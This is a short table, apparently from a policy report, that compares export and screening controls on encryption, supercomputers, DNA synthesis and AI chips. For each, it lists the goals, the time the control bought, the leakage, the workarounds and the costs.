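| Encryption | Keep foreign communications readable | Probably years for ordinary users, little for determined ones | PGP and printed source code | 805 foreign products by 1999 | Weak encryption that remained in use for decades |
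| Supercomputers | Deny powerful computers to hostile militaries | Perhaps a year or two for each new model | Sales to Russian weapons laboratories | Clusters of ordinary processors | Licences for common workstations |
| DNA screening | Keep dangerous sequences from malicious buyers | Unknown | 36 of 38 providers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus | Benchtop synthesisers | Cost of checking harmless orders |
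| AI chips | Preserve the American lead over China and limit military use | Probably months for leading models, longer for large-scale use | About 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a wide range | Efficient methods, rented chips and Huawei's processors | Lost Chinese sales, which demand elsewhere has so far replaced for NVIDIA |
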